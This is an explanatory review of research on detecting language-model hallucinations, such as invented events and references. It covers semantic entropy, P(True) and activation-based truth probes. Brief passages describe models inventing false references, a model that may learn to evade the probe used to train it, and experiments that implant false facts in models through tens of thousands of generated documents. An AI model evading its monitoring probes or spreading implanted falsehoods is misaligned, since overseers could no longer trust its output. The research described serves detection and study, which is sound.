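In another method, P(True), a program shows the model a question and the model's own answer, offers "True" and "False" as options, and records the probability the model assigns to "True". In the version that Farquhar and colleagues tested, the model first sees several other answers it generated, along with up to 20 worked examples.

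### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to ignore wording. Their program asks a question several times, sorts the answers into groups with the same meaning, and measures how widely the answers spread across the groups:

semantic entropy = −Σ p(c) × ln p(c)

Here, p(c) is the probability that an answer belongs to group c, and the sum covers all groups. If token probabilities aren't available, the share of answers in each group can be used as an estimate of p(c). This simpler version performed about as well.

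Suppose a model gives ten answers to the question about the date of the Bergen lecture:

| Date given | Answers | p(c) | −p(c) × ln p(c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | 4 | 0.4 | 0.37 |
| 3 June | 3 | 0.3 | 0.36 |
| 20 April | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| 9 September | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |

The last column adds up to an entropy of 1.28 nats, the unit used with natural logarithms. Ten identical dates would give 0, and ten different dates would give 2.30. Higher entropy makes the answer more suspect.

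Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. For example, "12 May" and "It was on the twelfth of May" belong together. Farquhar and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to make these judgements.

The result also depends on the temperature, a setting that controls how random the sampling is. At a temperature of 0, the software always picks the most probable token, so the ten answers would be identical and the entropy would be 0 even if the model had no information about the date. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. If each date were a single token, lowering the temperature to 0.5 would turn probabilities of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% into 53%, 30%, 13% and 3%, and the entropy would fall from 1.28 to 1.08.

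Farquhar and colleagues tested six models on five sets of questions, with ten answers to each question. Semantic entropy averaged an AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for P(True) and 0.69 for entropy based on exact wording. Semantic entropy's score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes. P(True) improved as models grew, so it may be more competitive on today's much larger models.

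The researchers don't expect the method to catch mistakes learned from false training text, systematic failures of reasoning, or falsehoods that a model produces because training rewarded them. They also used an older version of the SQuAD question set because a later version added unanswerable questions to induce mistakes. A question about the date of a lecture that never happened is also unanswerable, so the 0.79 doesn't directly measure performance on invented events.

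### How a precise date can expose an invention

Asking for a more precise detail can help this kind of detector tell a remembered event from an invented one. Suppose a model knows nothing about an event and chooses evenly among the possible answers. Two of its answers would agree half the time on a yes-or-no question, a quarter of the time on the season, and once in 365 tries on the exact date. A date the model knows well should come up nearly every time. Adding a date lowers the word probability of true and false sentences alike, but an invented date is more likely to change when the model answers again.

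Kalai and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro, a leading model of early 2026, answer each question twice and abstain if the two answers disagreed. Disagreement flagged about 68% of the wrong answers and 14% of the correct ones, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.77.

Academic references are a closer parallel to invented events, since a fake reference is a specific claim about something that doesn't exist. In *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) asked each of six models for 1,000 titles of existing computer science works. They searched Bing for each exact title and counted it as invented if nothing came up. Four experts checked 100 of the labels, and each agreed with at least 99. By this measure, GPT-4 invented 47% of its titles and ChatGPT 60%.

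The researchers then questioned each model about its own titles. In the direct test, they asked ten times whether each work existed and counted the "yes" answers. In the indirect test, they asked three times, in separate sessions, who had written it, and had the model estimate how much the lists of names overlapped. They took this idea from police interviews, in which detectives ask witnesses open questions separately.

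For GPT-4, the question about authors separated real titles from invented ones with an AUROC of 0.88, and the best direct question scored 0.89. The question about authors worked better than the direct ones for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the two tests worked best for every model, although neither test worked well on the smaller models.

Repeated questioning failed to flag some invented titles because they were so close to real ones that the model kept naming the same real people. GPT-4 invented a book called "Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making" and, when asked three times for its authors, always named Frederick Hillier and Gerald Lieberman, who wrote the real textbook "Introduction to Operations Research". For another invented title, "Exploratory Data Analysis and the Role of Visualization", it named John Tukey, who wrote the classic "Exploratory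 Data Analysis", in two of three answers.

Details of an invented lecture could behave in the same way. The answers in this table are made up for illustration:

| Question about the Bergen lecture | Ten answers | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|
| On what date was it? | Four dates, given 4, 3, 2 and 1 times | 1.28 |
| Who invited Bohr? | The museum 7 times, a student society 3 times | 0.61 |
| What was it about? | Quantum theory 10 times | 0 |

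Arbitrary details of an invented event, such as its date, tend to vary between answers because little in the model's training favours 12 May over 3 June. Typical details tend to repeat, since almost everything the model has learned about Bohr in 1926 points to quantum theory. Comparing answers can therefore expose a fabrication that includes arbitrary details, but it can miss one made up of typical details.

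### Deciding which answers agree

Sorting the answers into groups is difficult, partly because compatible dates can differ in precision. Farquhar and colleagues asked a model when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some answers gave "1998" and others "1 October 1998". The program put these compatible answers into separate groups and treated the model as uncertain. If it likewise separated six answers dating the Bergen lecture to "12 May 1926" from four giving "May 1926", the entropy would be 0.67 even though no two answers conflicted.

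Hoche and colleagues argue that the main weakness of such methods is this comparison step, not the formula that follows it. They tested common comparison tools on sets of 1,000 pairs of answers. A sentence encoder gave an average similarity of 0.91 out of 1 to pairs that differed only in the key fact. Entailment classifiers had the opposite problem, giving an average score of only 0.29 to pairs of correct answers that differed greatly in length, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence about the capital of France.

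Either mistake could make the entropy misleading in the Bergen example. An encoder might treat all four dates as the same answer, which would reduce the entropy from 1.28 to 0. An entailment classifier might split ten answers that give the same date into several groups because they are worded differently.

Hoche and colleagues trained a replacement encoder on answers that Llama 3.1 8B gave when asked the same question several times. Each training example contained two correct answers and one wrong one, and the encoder learned to place the correct ones close together and the wrong one further away. It encodes each answer together with the question, so it can focus on the fact at issue.

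Using the new encoder in existing methods improved 120 of 126 results. The best version reached an average AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the best earlier method. It also takes less compute, because ten answers need ten passes through the encoder instead of a separate comparison for each of the 45 pairs. But it measures only whether answers agree, so ten identical false dates would still form a single group.

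### Errors that never vary

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call these repeated mistakes self-consistent errors. They took the answer a model gives at temperature 0 and, if it was wrong, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5. If all 16 answers had the same meaning, the error counted as self-consistent. They built separate test sets for self-consistent and varying errors, with the same number of errors in each and equally many correct answers.

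The table shows the AUROC of several methods for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ, a set of science questions. The probe uses the model's activations.

| Method | Varying errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.88 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability | 0.82 | 0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Probe | 0.92 | 0.79 |
| Probe with a second model added | 0.94 | 0.87 |

Semantic entropy fell from one of the best scores to slightly worse than guessing. The design of the test partly guarantees this. Tan and colleagues selected the errors because their samples agreed, and semantic entropy then measured agreement at the same temperature. Ideally, every self-consistent error would have an entropy of 0. If a share *q* of the correct answers also had an entropy of 0, each of those would tie with the errors, and all other correct answers would look more suspect than the errors:

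AUROC = q × 0.5 + (1 − q) × 0 = q/2

The score could then never exceed 0.5. Across four models and two sets of questions, it ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The few results just above 0.5 probably come from fresh samples and imperfect grouping.

The declines in the other methods are more informative, because Tan and colleagues didn't use those methods to select the errors. Wrong answers that a model repeats also tend to have higher token probabilities, and their activations look more like those of correct answers. P(True) beat semantic entropy on self-consistent errors in seven of the eight combinations of model and question set, so asking a model directly whether its answer is true can reveal some uncertainty that repeated sampling misses.

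How much this affects a detector depends on the mix of errors. With the scores in the table, semantic entropy would have an overall AUROC of about 0.80 if one error in five were self-consistent, but 0.67 if half were. Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in nine models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer varying errors, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed about the same or rose slightly. A larger model may therefore make fewer errors overall, but a larger share of them will be self-consistent errors, which semantic entropy can't catch.

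A model can make a self-consistent error without being completely certain. Suppose it chooses between two dates and gives the wrong one a probability of 82% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, that probability rises to about 95%, and 15 samples have roughly an even chance of all giving the wrong date. Sampling at a higher temperature might make some of these errors vary, but it would also make more of the correct answers vary.

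Different models often make different self-consistent errors. Of the questions on which Qwen2.5 14B made one, only 9.6% led Llama 3.1 70B to make the same error consistently. Tan and colleagues therefore had a second model read each question and answer, trained another probe on its activations, and combined the two scores:

combined score = (1 − λ) × first model's score + λ × second model's score

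They chose the weight λ on a separate set of examples. In a test on answers from Qwen2.5 7B, a probe on that model alone scored 0.83 on self-consistent errors. Adding a Llama model with 3 billion parameters raised the score to 0.85, and one with 70 billion raised it to 0.88. With a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, the best weight was 1, which ignores the original model's activations. Part of the gain may therefore come from using a more knowledgeable model.

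The second model might help flag an invented lecture just by being unsure of a date that the first model repeats, even if it doesn't know where Bohr was. Two models are less likely to agree on a date like 12 May than on a topic like quantum theory, so the second model should help more with arbitrary details than with typical ones.

### Confident errors about known facts

Models sometimes make confident errors on questions they can answer correctly. In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found trivia questions that a model got right six times out of six, then asked them again in a different setting. In one version, the user was a child who needed help with a school project. In another, two students were taking a hard test in which a guess was better than no answer. The researchers kept the questions that the model now got wrong.

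One study measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap in probability between the two most probable tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, it used the threshold that best separated wrong answers from correct ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still fell on the confident side of the threshold.

Training a model to follow instructions, as is done for chatbots, made its certainty less useful for spotting errors. With the child's prompt, about a fifth of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about a fifth of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. A larger model did not solve the problem either, since Gemma 2 27B was at least as confident in its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version.

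These errors were not just random noise. For Llama 3.1 8B, 27% of the confident errors that appeared in either setting appeared in both, compared with less than 4% for randomly chosen errors. (These figures use token probability and questions from TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions.)

The finding applies only indirectly to invented events, because the Bergen lecture has no true date that a model could have learned. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same group, covers such cases better. It sorts hallucinations by whether the model has the relevant knowledge and whether it is certain. An answer given with certainty but without knowledge is an "uninformed guess", which may come from a memorised falsehood or a confident invention. The ten identical dates for the Bergen lecture would fall into this category.

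Adjusting a model's activations cannot recover a date the model had no way to learn, but it can reduce errors when the model has the relevant knowledge. Simhi and colleagues reduced errors by as much as 22% in those cases, compared with less than 8% where the models lacked the knowledge.

### Allowing "I don't know"

Kim and colleagues also compared detectors on the two kinds of error that their rephrasing test separates. They call the persistent errors confabulations and the correctable ones semantic illusions. They tested 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, and asked the methods' developers to run the experiments. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B answered questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA.

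The typical correctable question got a right answer on only 13% to 17% of its paraphrases. On average, the paraphrases didn't make the right answer more probable, so they don't seem to have contained hints. The labels became fairly stable after about ten paraphrases.

Kim and colleagues scored the detectors under both sets of instructions. The first always required an answer, while the second also allowed "I don't know", which turned most of the persistent errors into expressions of uncertainty. The detectors received only the original questions, without the paraphrases or labels.

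The table shows the averages for the seven detectors based on uncertainty:

| | Persistent errors | Correctable errors | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suspicion score, answer demanded** | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| **Suspicion score, "I don't know" allowed** | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| **Missed, answer demanded** | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| **Missed, "I don't know" allowed** | 50% | 36% | 31% |

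Both times, the detectors gave their highest scores to text that expressed uncertainty. Kim and colleagues consider this a failure because, by their definition, an answer that expresses doubt isn't a hallucination. A detector could get a good overall score by flagging doubts that a reader can already see.

That criticism is probably too harsh for many of these cases. When every instruction demanded an answer, the model expressed uncertainty on only 2% of the questions it got wrong. Allowing "I don't know" raised this to 32%, so most of the questions behind the increase had previously received only confident wrong answers. A detector is useful when it flags a confident false answer that the model would have withdrawn if given the option.

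The miss rate rose from 34% to 50% because the extra instruction changed how the researchers sorted the errors, not because the detectors got worse. Allowing "I don't know" separated the easier cases, where the model sometimes expressed uncertainty, from the 4% of wrongly answered questions on which it never did. The detectors missed half of that smaller group. When both groups are combined in proportion to their size, the detectors missed about a third of the errors, the same as without the instruction.

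Individual detectors also varied widely around these averages. For that last group, the standard deviation across the seven methods was 34 percentage points, so some must have missed far more than half and others far less. Methods that inferred doubt from the wording of an answer were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based detectors, those that used activations were best at finding persistent errors.

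Correcting errors was even harder than detecting them. The uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the correctable errors they detected, but only 2% to 4% of the persistent ones. Methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

Kim and colleagues expect models to express doubt more often in future. If models do, a larger share of the remaining errors will be confident ones, and an uncertainty-based detector will have less to find. The result suggests that an easy first step for someone checking an answer today is to ask again and explicitly allow "I don't know", though a model that repeats "12 May" may still be wrong.

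### From trivia to narrated events

The experiments by Tan, Simhi, Kim and their colleagues all used short questions with known answers. An account of an invented event contains more details, which could help a detector by providing more chances to find one that varies. But the lack of a true answer could hinder it, since rephrasing the question cannot bring out the true date of a lecture that never happened. The only correct reply is to reject the premise or admit ignorance.

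To check longer texts, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who had Wikipedia pages but little else about them online. They split the biographies into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and compared three new answers to each question with the original claim. They used questions rather than generating each sentence again because one version might describe a person's family and the next their job. The method detected false claims better than P(True) or asking the model whether the claim was likely to be true.

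A much larger test gave weaker results. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including the 2025 models Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, on 500 requests for biographies and 400 for facts about science and geography. Writing a question for each claim and comparing the answers gave AUROCs of only 0.62 to 0.65 on the biographies and 0.56 to 0.59 on the other texts, even with the best way of comparing them.

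Bouchard and colleagues think their claims were often too small to make good questions. For example, one claim was that Katherine Ryan was an actor. She is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer, so answers to "What was her profession?" can vary without any being wrong. Asking "Was Katherine Ryan an actor?" gives the answer away. Farquhar and colleagues had used larger claims, which may explain their better results.

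Invented events are even harder to detect with uncertainty estimates. The question "On what date did Bohr lecture in Bergen?" assumes the lecture happened, so even widely varying answers would show uncertainty only about the date. Asking "Did Bohr lecture in Bergen?" tests the event itself, but the wording encourages a yes, and ten yeses would look like certainty.

A false premise can also lead a model to add false details that fit it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023) reports that GPT-4 wrongly said 9677 was not prime and justified this with the false equation 13 × 745 = 9677. When asked separately, the model correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. Similarly, once a text has placed Bohr in Bergen, the model may add a host, a hall and a topic that fit the story. A checker would do better to start a new conversation and ask where Bohr lectured in May 1926,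 without mentioning Bergen.

Bouchard and colleagues had more success with a method that needs no questions. They generated each text ten more times and used an entailment classifier to estimate how strongly each new version supported a claim from the original:

confidence in a claim = average support across the new versions

The method gave AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.79 on the biographies and 0.67 to 0.72 on the other texts. More elaborate methods did little or no better, and five new versions worked nearly as well as ten. Removing the half of the claims with the least support from Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies raised the share of correct claims from 72% to about 90%.

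Suppose a model's biography of Bohr mentioned an invented lecture in Bergen, and a program compared that claim with ten new versions of the biography. If none of them mentioned the lecture, the claim would get almost no support and the program would flag it, however plausible it sounded. But the new versions might also leave out Bohr's real flight to Britain in the bomb bay of a Mosquito, and the program would then flag that too.

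Bouchard and colleagues also tried a more lenient score that counted only contradictions and did not penalize claims that the new versions left out. It did worse for every model on both sets of texts. A detail's absence from the new versions is therefore useful evidence of an error on average, but a program that relies on it will sometimes remove true details because they are obscure.

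## Do probes of a model's internal activations flag them?

Repeated sampling can't expose an invented date that a model gives every time. But the model's activations might differ between making up a date and recalling one, and a probe can learn to detect the difference. In experiments by Tan, Kim and their colleagues, methods that used activations did best on persistent errors. Probes also require little extra computation, because the model already computes its activations as it writes.

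### How a probe works

A model processes each token in a series of steps called layers. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 of them, and each produces 4,096 numbers per token. To train a probe, researchers collect statements they know to be true or false, run them through the model, and record the activations at one layer, often at the last token of each statement. A linear probe turns these activations into a probability that the statement is false:

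p = σ(w · h + b)

Here, h is the list of activations, w is an equally long list of weights, and b is a constant. The probe multiplies each activation by its weight, adds up the results and adds b. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts the total into p, a number between 0 and 1. Training leaves the language model unchanged and adjusts w and b until p is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones.

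Suppose a layer had only two activations, and training gave the probe weights of 2 and −1 and a constant of −0.5. A statement with activations of 1.2 and 0.4 would get a total of 2.4 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 1.5, so p would be 0.82. A statement with activations of 0.3 and 0.9 would get a total of −0.8, so p would be 0.31.

A probe can learn any property that separates the true statements in its training set from the false ones. If every false statement is absurd, a probe that detects absurdity will score as well as one that detects falsehood. The difference will show only when someone tests the probes on plausible falsehoods.

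### From flying zebras to plausible errors

In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), Azaria and Mitchell trained one of the first truth probes, a small neural network rather than a linear probe. They took most of their true statements from tables of facts about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals and companies, and made false ones by swapping in a random entry. For example, they gave hydrogen an atomic number of 34 and described the zebra as flying. They trained the probe on all topics but one and tested it on the one left out. With Llama 2 7B, the probe was right 83% of the time. A language model that was given a few labelled examples and asked to judge the statements was right only 54% of the time.

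The probe might have been detecting improbable text instead of falsehood. Marks and Tegmark examined this possibility in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), partly with negated statements. "Bohr was not born in Tokyo" is true but an odd thing to write, while "Bohr was not born in Copenhagen" is false but mentions a city that often appears near his name. Among their negated statements, the true ones tended to be less probable, so a probe that measured probability would have tended to score false statements as more likely to be true. Probes trained on true and false statements did better than that. A probe trained only to separate likely from unlikely text was generally poor at identifying true statements.

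Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, reproduced Azaria and Mitchell's results and then made the false statements more believable. For each true statement, they substituted every other entry in the table and computed each version's perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is for the model. They kept only false versions whose perplexity was less than 10% above the true statement's. They also dropped facts that the model didn't seem to have learned.

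The table shows how often probes trained on the original statements were right about each set, using layer 16 of Llama 2 7B.

| Topic | Random falsehoods | Plausible falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| Cities | 92% | 89% |
| Inventions | 88% | 79% |
| Companies | 87% | 78% |
| Animals | 79% | 58% |
| Chemical elements | 70% | 68% |
| **Average** | **83%** | **74%** |

The implausible statements had therefore made the original test easier, especially for animals, although the new set contained only 116 animal statements. The probe still did much better than guessing on the plausible falsehoods, which often had a lower perplexity than the true statements, so it must have picked up something besides the probability of the text. Training on the plausible falsehoods raised the average only to 77%.

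Probes did much worse on answers that the models wrote themselves. Servedio and colleagues had two small models, Llama 2 7B and OPT 6.7B, answer each trivia question ten times, and kept the questions that a model got right about half the time. Probes trained and tested on these answers were right at most 59% of the time. The test was deliberately hard, and the models were old. Semantic entropy would not help either, because the right and wrong answers to a question come from the same samples and so have the same entropy.

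### Flagging invented details in long answers

Probes did much better when they were trained on long answers in which a checker had labelled each name, date and citation. For *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) collected more than 20,000 prompts about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases. They told the models to include as many names, dates, places and figures as possible, but never asked them to write anything false.

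Claude Sonnet 4 then picked out the specific details in each answer, searched the web for them, and labelled each one as supported, not supported or impossible to verify. Obeso and colleagues counted the last two as hallucinated. Labelling took about 45 seconds and cost about $0.70 per answer, but the finished probe needs no searches.

The labels contain many mistakes, so even a probe that made none would not get a perfect score. A person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 84%. In another test, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The labelling system caught 81% of the errors but also flagged 16% of the unchanged details.

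The probe scores every token and gives each detail the score of its highest-scoring token. If the tokens in "12 May 1926" scored 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, the date would score 0.8. This suits invented dates because the day may be the only part that is wrong. The probe was trained to give a high score to at least one token in each invented detail and low scores to all the tokens in a supported one.

Obeso and colleagues also trained a stronger version, which adds small adjustable components to the model's layers. These can change what the model writes, so the researchers tried penalties that kept its output close to the original. The table shows each method's AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

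| Test | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | Probe with added components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Trivia questions | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Maths problems | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

The researchers kept the medical benchmark out of the training data, which also contained no maths problems. Most of the training labels concerned names, dates and similar details, so the result on maths suggests that the probe learned a more general sign of error. The stronger version also scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on long factual answers from three other models, made by Google, Alibaba and Mistral.

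The comparison on long answers may understate how well semantic entropy works. The researchers cut the text just before each detail and had the model continue it ten times. After "Niels Bohr lectured in", one continuation might name a city and another a year, so the continuations can differ without any being wrong. The probes still did clearly better on the trivia questions, which avoid this problem because each one asks for a particular fact.

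The models were poor at detecting hallucinations in their own long answers. When the researchers asked a model whether a sentence it had just written contained a hallucination, its replies gave an AUROC of only 0.58 to 0.68, compared with 0.81 to 0.89 on trivia. The activations therefore contained information about errors in long answers that was missing from the models' replies.

A probe on one model could also check text written by another, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. The signal can't depend entirely on fabricating the text, since it also appears in a model that only reads it. Probes on larger models did better, which fits Tan and colleagues' finding that a second, more knowledgeable model helps catch errors that the first one repeats.

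Probes trained only on trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long answers. When tested on trivia answers, the probes trained on long answers scored less than 0.05 below those trained on trivia. A good score on short questions is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on a biography or an account of an event.

### Real names in false relationships

Obeso and colleagues describe false relationships between real things as the main limitation of their approach. A probe for invented names has nothing to detect in "Niels Bohr lectured in Bergen", because both names are real.

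Their labels did cover some errors of this kind. They told Claude to count a detail as correct only if it was right in the context of its sentence, so a real city in a false claim could count as hallucinated. Claude also marked some longer phrases, such as "elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946". The academy exists, but the election may not have happened. Half of the marked passages were five tokens or fewer, and about a tenth were longer than 13.

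The probes worked about equally well on dates, people and organisations. This is mildly encouraging for detecting invented events, which often contain a false date. But each of these groups mixed details that don't exist with real ones used in the wrong place, and the researchers did not score the two separately. So the AUROC for a false account made entirely of real names could be considerably higher or lower than 0.87.

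The labels also fail to separate invented details from true ones that are poorly documented. Claude had instructions to be cautious about highly specific or obscure claims and to mark them as unverifiable if it could not confirm them, so some true details must have counted as hallucinations. A probe trained on these labels would learn to flag both invented lectures and real ones that left little trace online.

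### Using a probe as an alarm

The best probe on Llama 3.3 70B caught 72% of hallucinated details in long factual answers when its threshold was set to flag 10% of supported details. Suppose an answer about Bohr contains 60 details, 12 of them false. The probe would flag about nine of the false details, miss three, and wrongly flag about five of the 48 true ones. That could be useful to an editor with time to check 14 details, but the answer would not be safe to publish unchecked.

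Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to stop answers as the model wrote them. On SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions, they replaced an answer with "I don't know" as soon as any token scored above 0.5 on the probe. Llama 3.3 70B then answered 19% of the questions instead of 76%, and its accuracy on those it answered rose from 28% to 50%. These figures imply that wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%.

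A more complex probe may not do much better. Liang and Wang (2025), in *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models*, replaced the linear probe with a small neural network and tested it on long answers from Qwen2.5 7B. At the same rate of false alarms, it caught 70% of hallucinated details, compared with 69% for the linear probe. They report a larger gain in AUROC, but the published AUROC and accuracy figures are identical to four decimal places, so one set is probably a mistake.

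Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, use one probe to find the claims in an answer and another to estimate whether each claim is false. Their team at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, trained the probes on answers from Google's Gemma 3 12B. Gemini 2.5 Pro supplied the labels after searching the web.

The second probe had an AUROC of 0.94 when Gemini marked out the claims for it. In actual use, the first probe had to find the claims, and the text came from a further-trained version of Gemma. Between 85% and 88% of the claims that the system flagged were false, but it caught only 56% to 61% of the false claims. It missed the others partly because the researchers did not adjust the threshold for the test. A lower threshold would have caught more false claims but produced more false alarms.

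Prasad and colleagues then used probes to train the model. Whenever the system flagged a claim, Gemma had to keep, withdraw or correct it, and further probes scored the withdrawals and corrections. The finished system, which picked the best of 32 attempts at each correction, produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original model. Of those 58 points, 35 came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate. Another 13 came from the corrections themselves, and 10 came from training, which changed how the model wrote even without corrections. The model made about as many claims after training as before, so the improvement did not come just from writing less.

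The probes cost about $3,800 to run for most of the training, compared with an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search. A model trained against a probe may learn to evade the probe instead of making fewer false claims. The researchers reduced this risk by running the probes on a frozen copy of the original model, and they saw no sign of evasion. However, they used Gemini both to label the training data and to count the remaining errors, so the results would not include falsehoods that Gemini tends to miss.

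### False facts trained into a model

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared plausible falsehoods with implausible ones, which none of these experiments on long answers did. They trained models to accept false facts in four grades of plausibility. For each fact, they generated 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook passages, that presented it as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

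They first used an ordinary truth probe, trained on 200 general-knowledge questions. They tested it on each false fact and the true fact it replaced, and counted the probe as fooled only if it rated the false one as true and the true one as false. The probe was usually fooled for most facts, except the most egregious ones.

A second, stricter test gave the probe much more help. The researchers trained 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single copy of Llama 3.1 8B. The test also included 20 facts that needed no extra training. They trained a linear probe on 59 of the 60 topics, with the false facts labelled as false, and tested it on the remaining topic, repeating this for every topic. Because the model had learned some true facts in the same way as the false ones, a probe could not succeed just by detecting which facts came from generated documents.

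| Grade | Example of a false fact | Result of the stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| After the model's knowledge cutoff | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Missed every fact |
| Before the cutoff | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Missed three of five |
| Subtle | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Caught |
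| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Caught |

A model's knowledge cutoff is the date its original training text ends. Indonesia did join BRICS, a group of large emerging economies, in January 2025, and Johnson did join LIV Golf.

The pattern supports the view that plausible falsehoods are harder for probes to catch, but the grades differ in more than plausibility. The probe may have missed the false claims about events after the model's cutoff simply because the model had no earlier information that contradicted them. Slocum and colleagues also picked newsworthy real events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, and many of the false versions said that the event had not happened. These plausible denials of surprising events differ from a plausible invention such as the Bergen lecture.

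The events from before the cutoff are better evidence, because the model's training data included accounts of what really happened. The stricter probe still missed three of the five, but that is a very small sample.

The probe's successful detections are also hard to interpret. The researchers found that a probe of this kind responded to patterns linked to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text was. The generated documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages did. The probe may have detected traces of these unusual documents, in which case it could separate a false fact from true ones even if the model had fully accepted the false one.

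Putting a false fact in the model's instructions, without any training, could also fool the ordinary probe, but the model often abandoned the fact when another model argued against it. The probe's score can therefore depend on what the preceding text asserts, even when the model doesn't hold to it for long. In a long fabrication, a truth probe might rate the later details as true because they agree with the earlier ones.

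### Whether trained-in falsehoods resemble fabrications

One could object that a model trained on 40,000 documents about a false event isn't making anything up when it describes that event. The documents averaged about 500 tokens, so the model saw roughly 20 million tokens supporting each falsehood. It repeats what it learned, much as a model might repeat a popular misconception. But no document describes the Bergen lecture, so a model that describes it is inventing something to fill a gap in its knowledge. A probe could classify a learned falsehood as true and still detect when the model lacks knowledge.

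Sutradhar and Roger (2026) provide some evidence in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?* that this kind of training removes a warning sign. They used a Jacobian lens, which translates activations from the middle of a model into the words that those activations make more likely in its output. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "incorrect" came up while Qwen3 8B processed text about a false fact.

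In the original model, these words were much more prominent when the prompt contained a false fact than when it contained no fact. They were not prominent in a model trained on documents supporting that false fact, but they became prominent again when the same kind of model saw a false fact it had not been trained on. Slocum and colleagues' results may therefore underestimate how well probes detect a falsehood the model has never learned as true.

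The signal can also disappear when the model hasn't been trained on the particular fact. Sutradhar and Roger trained another model on documents about thousands of false facts, placing each fact in a special tag before its document. When they put a new false fact in the tag, the falsity words were no more prominent than for a true one. This model had learned to accept whatever the tag contained. Ordinary chatbots haven't learned this, so the result doesn't show that the signal usually disappears in them.

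The objection weakens Slocum and colleagues' results as evidence about fabrications, but it doesn't show that truth probes would catch the Bergen lecture. Qwen's falsity words presumably depended on knowledge that conflicted with the false fact. A model trained on many texts about gravity can reject an inverse-cube law, but its training data may contain nothing that rules out a lecture in Bergen. Obeso and colleagues' probes are a better guide because they learned from errors that models made without special training or a request to lie.

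### Invented names and familiar fiction

Probes may also respond to whether a name is familiar. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) introduced a probe with a third category, "neither", for statements that are neither true nor false about the real world. This probe was more accurate than probes with only "true" and "false" categories, even when those could abstain.

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) used this probe to compare two kinds of "neither" statement in 21 models. The first kind was about well-known fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, the home of the cartoon character SpongeBob, is in the Pacific Ocean. The second used newly invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

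They tested how far each kind disturbed a model's judgement of real facts. In one experiment, they placed 100 fictional or invented statements before a question about a true one. In the other, they retrained the probe with the fictional or invented statements labelled as true. Both times, they measured the share of true statements that lost their "true" verdict:

retraction rate = true statements no longer accepted ÷ true statements accepted before

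The table shows the median rates in the first experiment.

| Statements placed before the question | City locations | Word definitions |
|---|---|---|
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |
| Invented, with names modelled on real words | 51% | 49% |
| Invented, with names modelled on fictional words | 53% | 67% |

Invented names affected the models' answers much more than familiar fiction did. The effect on the probes was small. After retraining, the probes rejected fewer than 2% of the true statements about cities that they had previously accepted, fewer than 4% of those about medicines and fewer than 8% of the definitions. The difference between fictional and invented names was also less consistent for the probes than for the models' answers.

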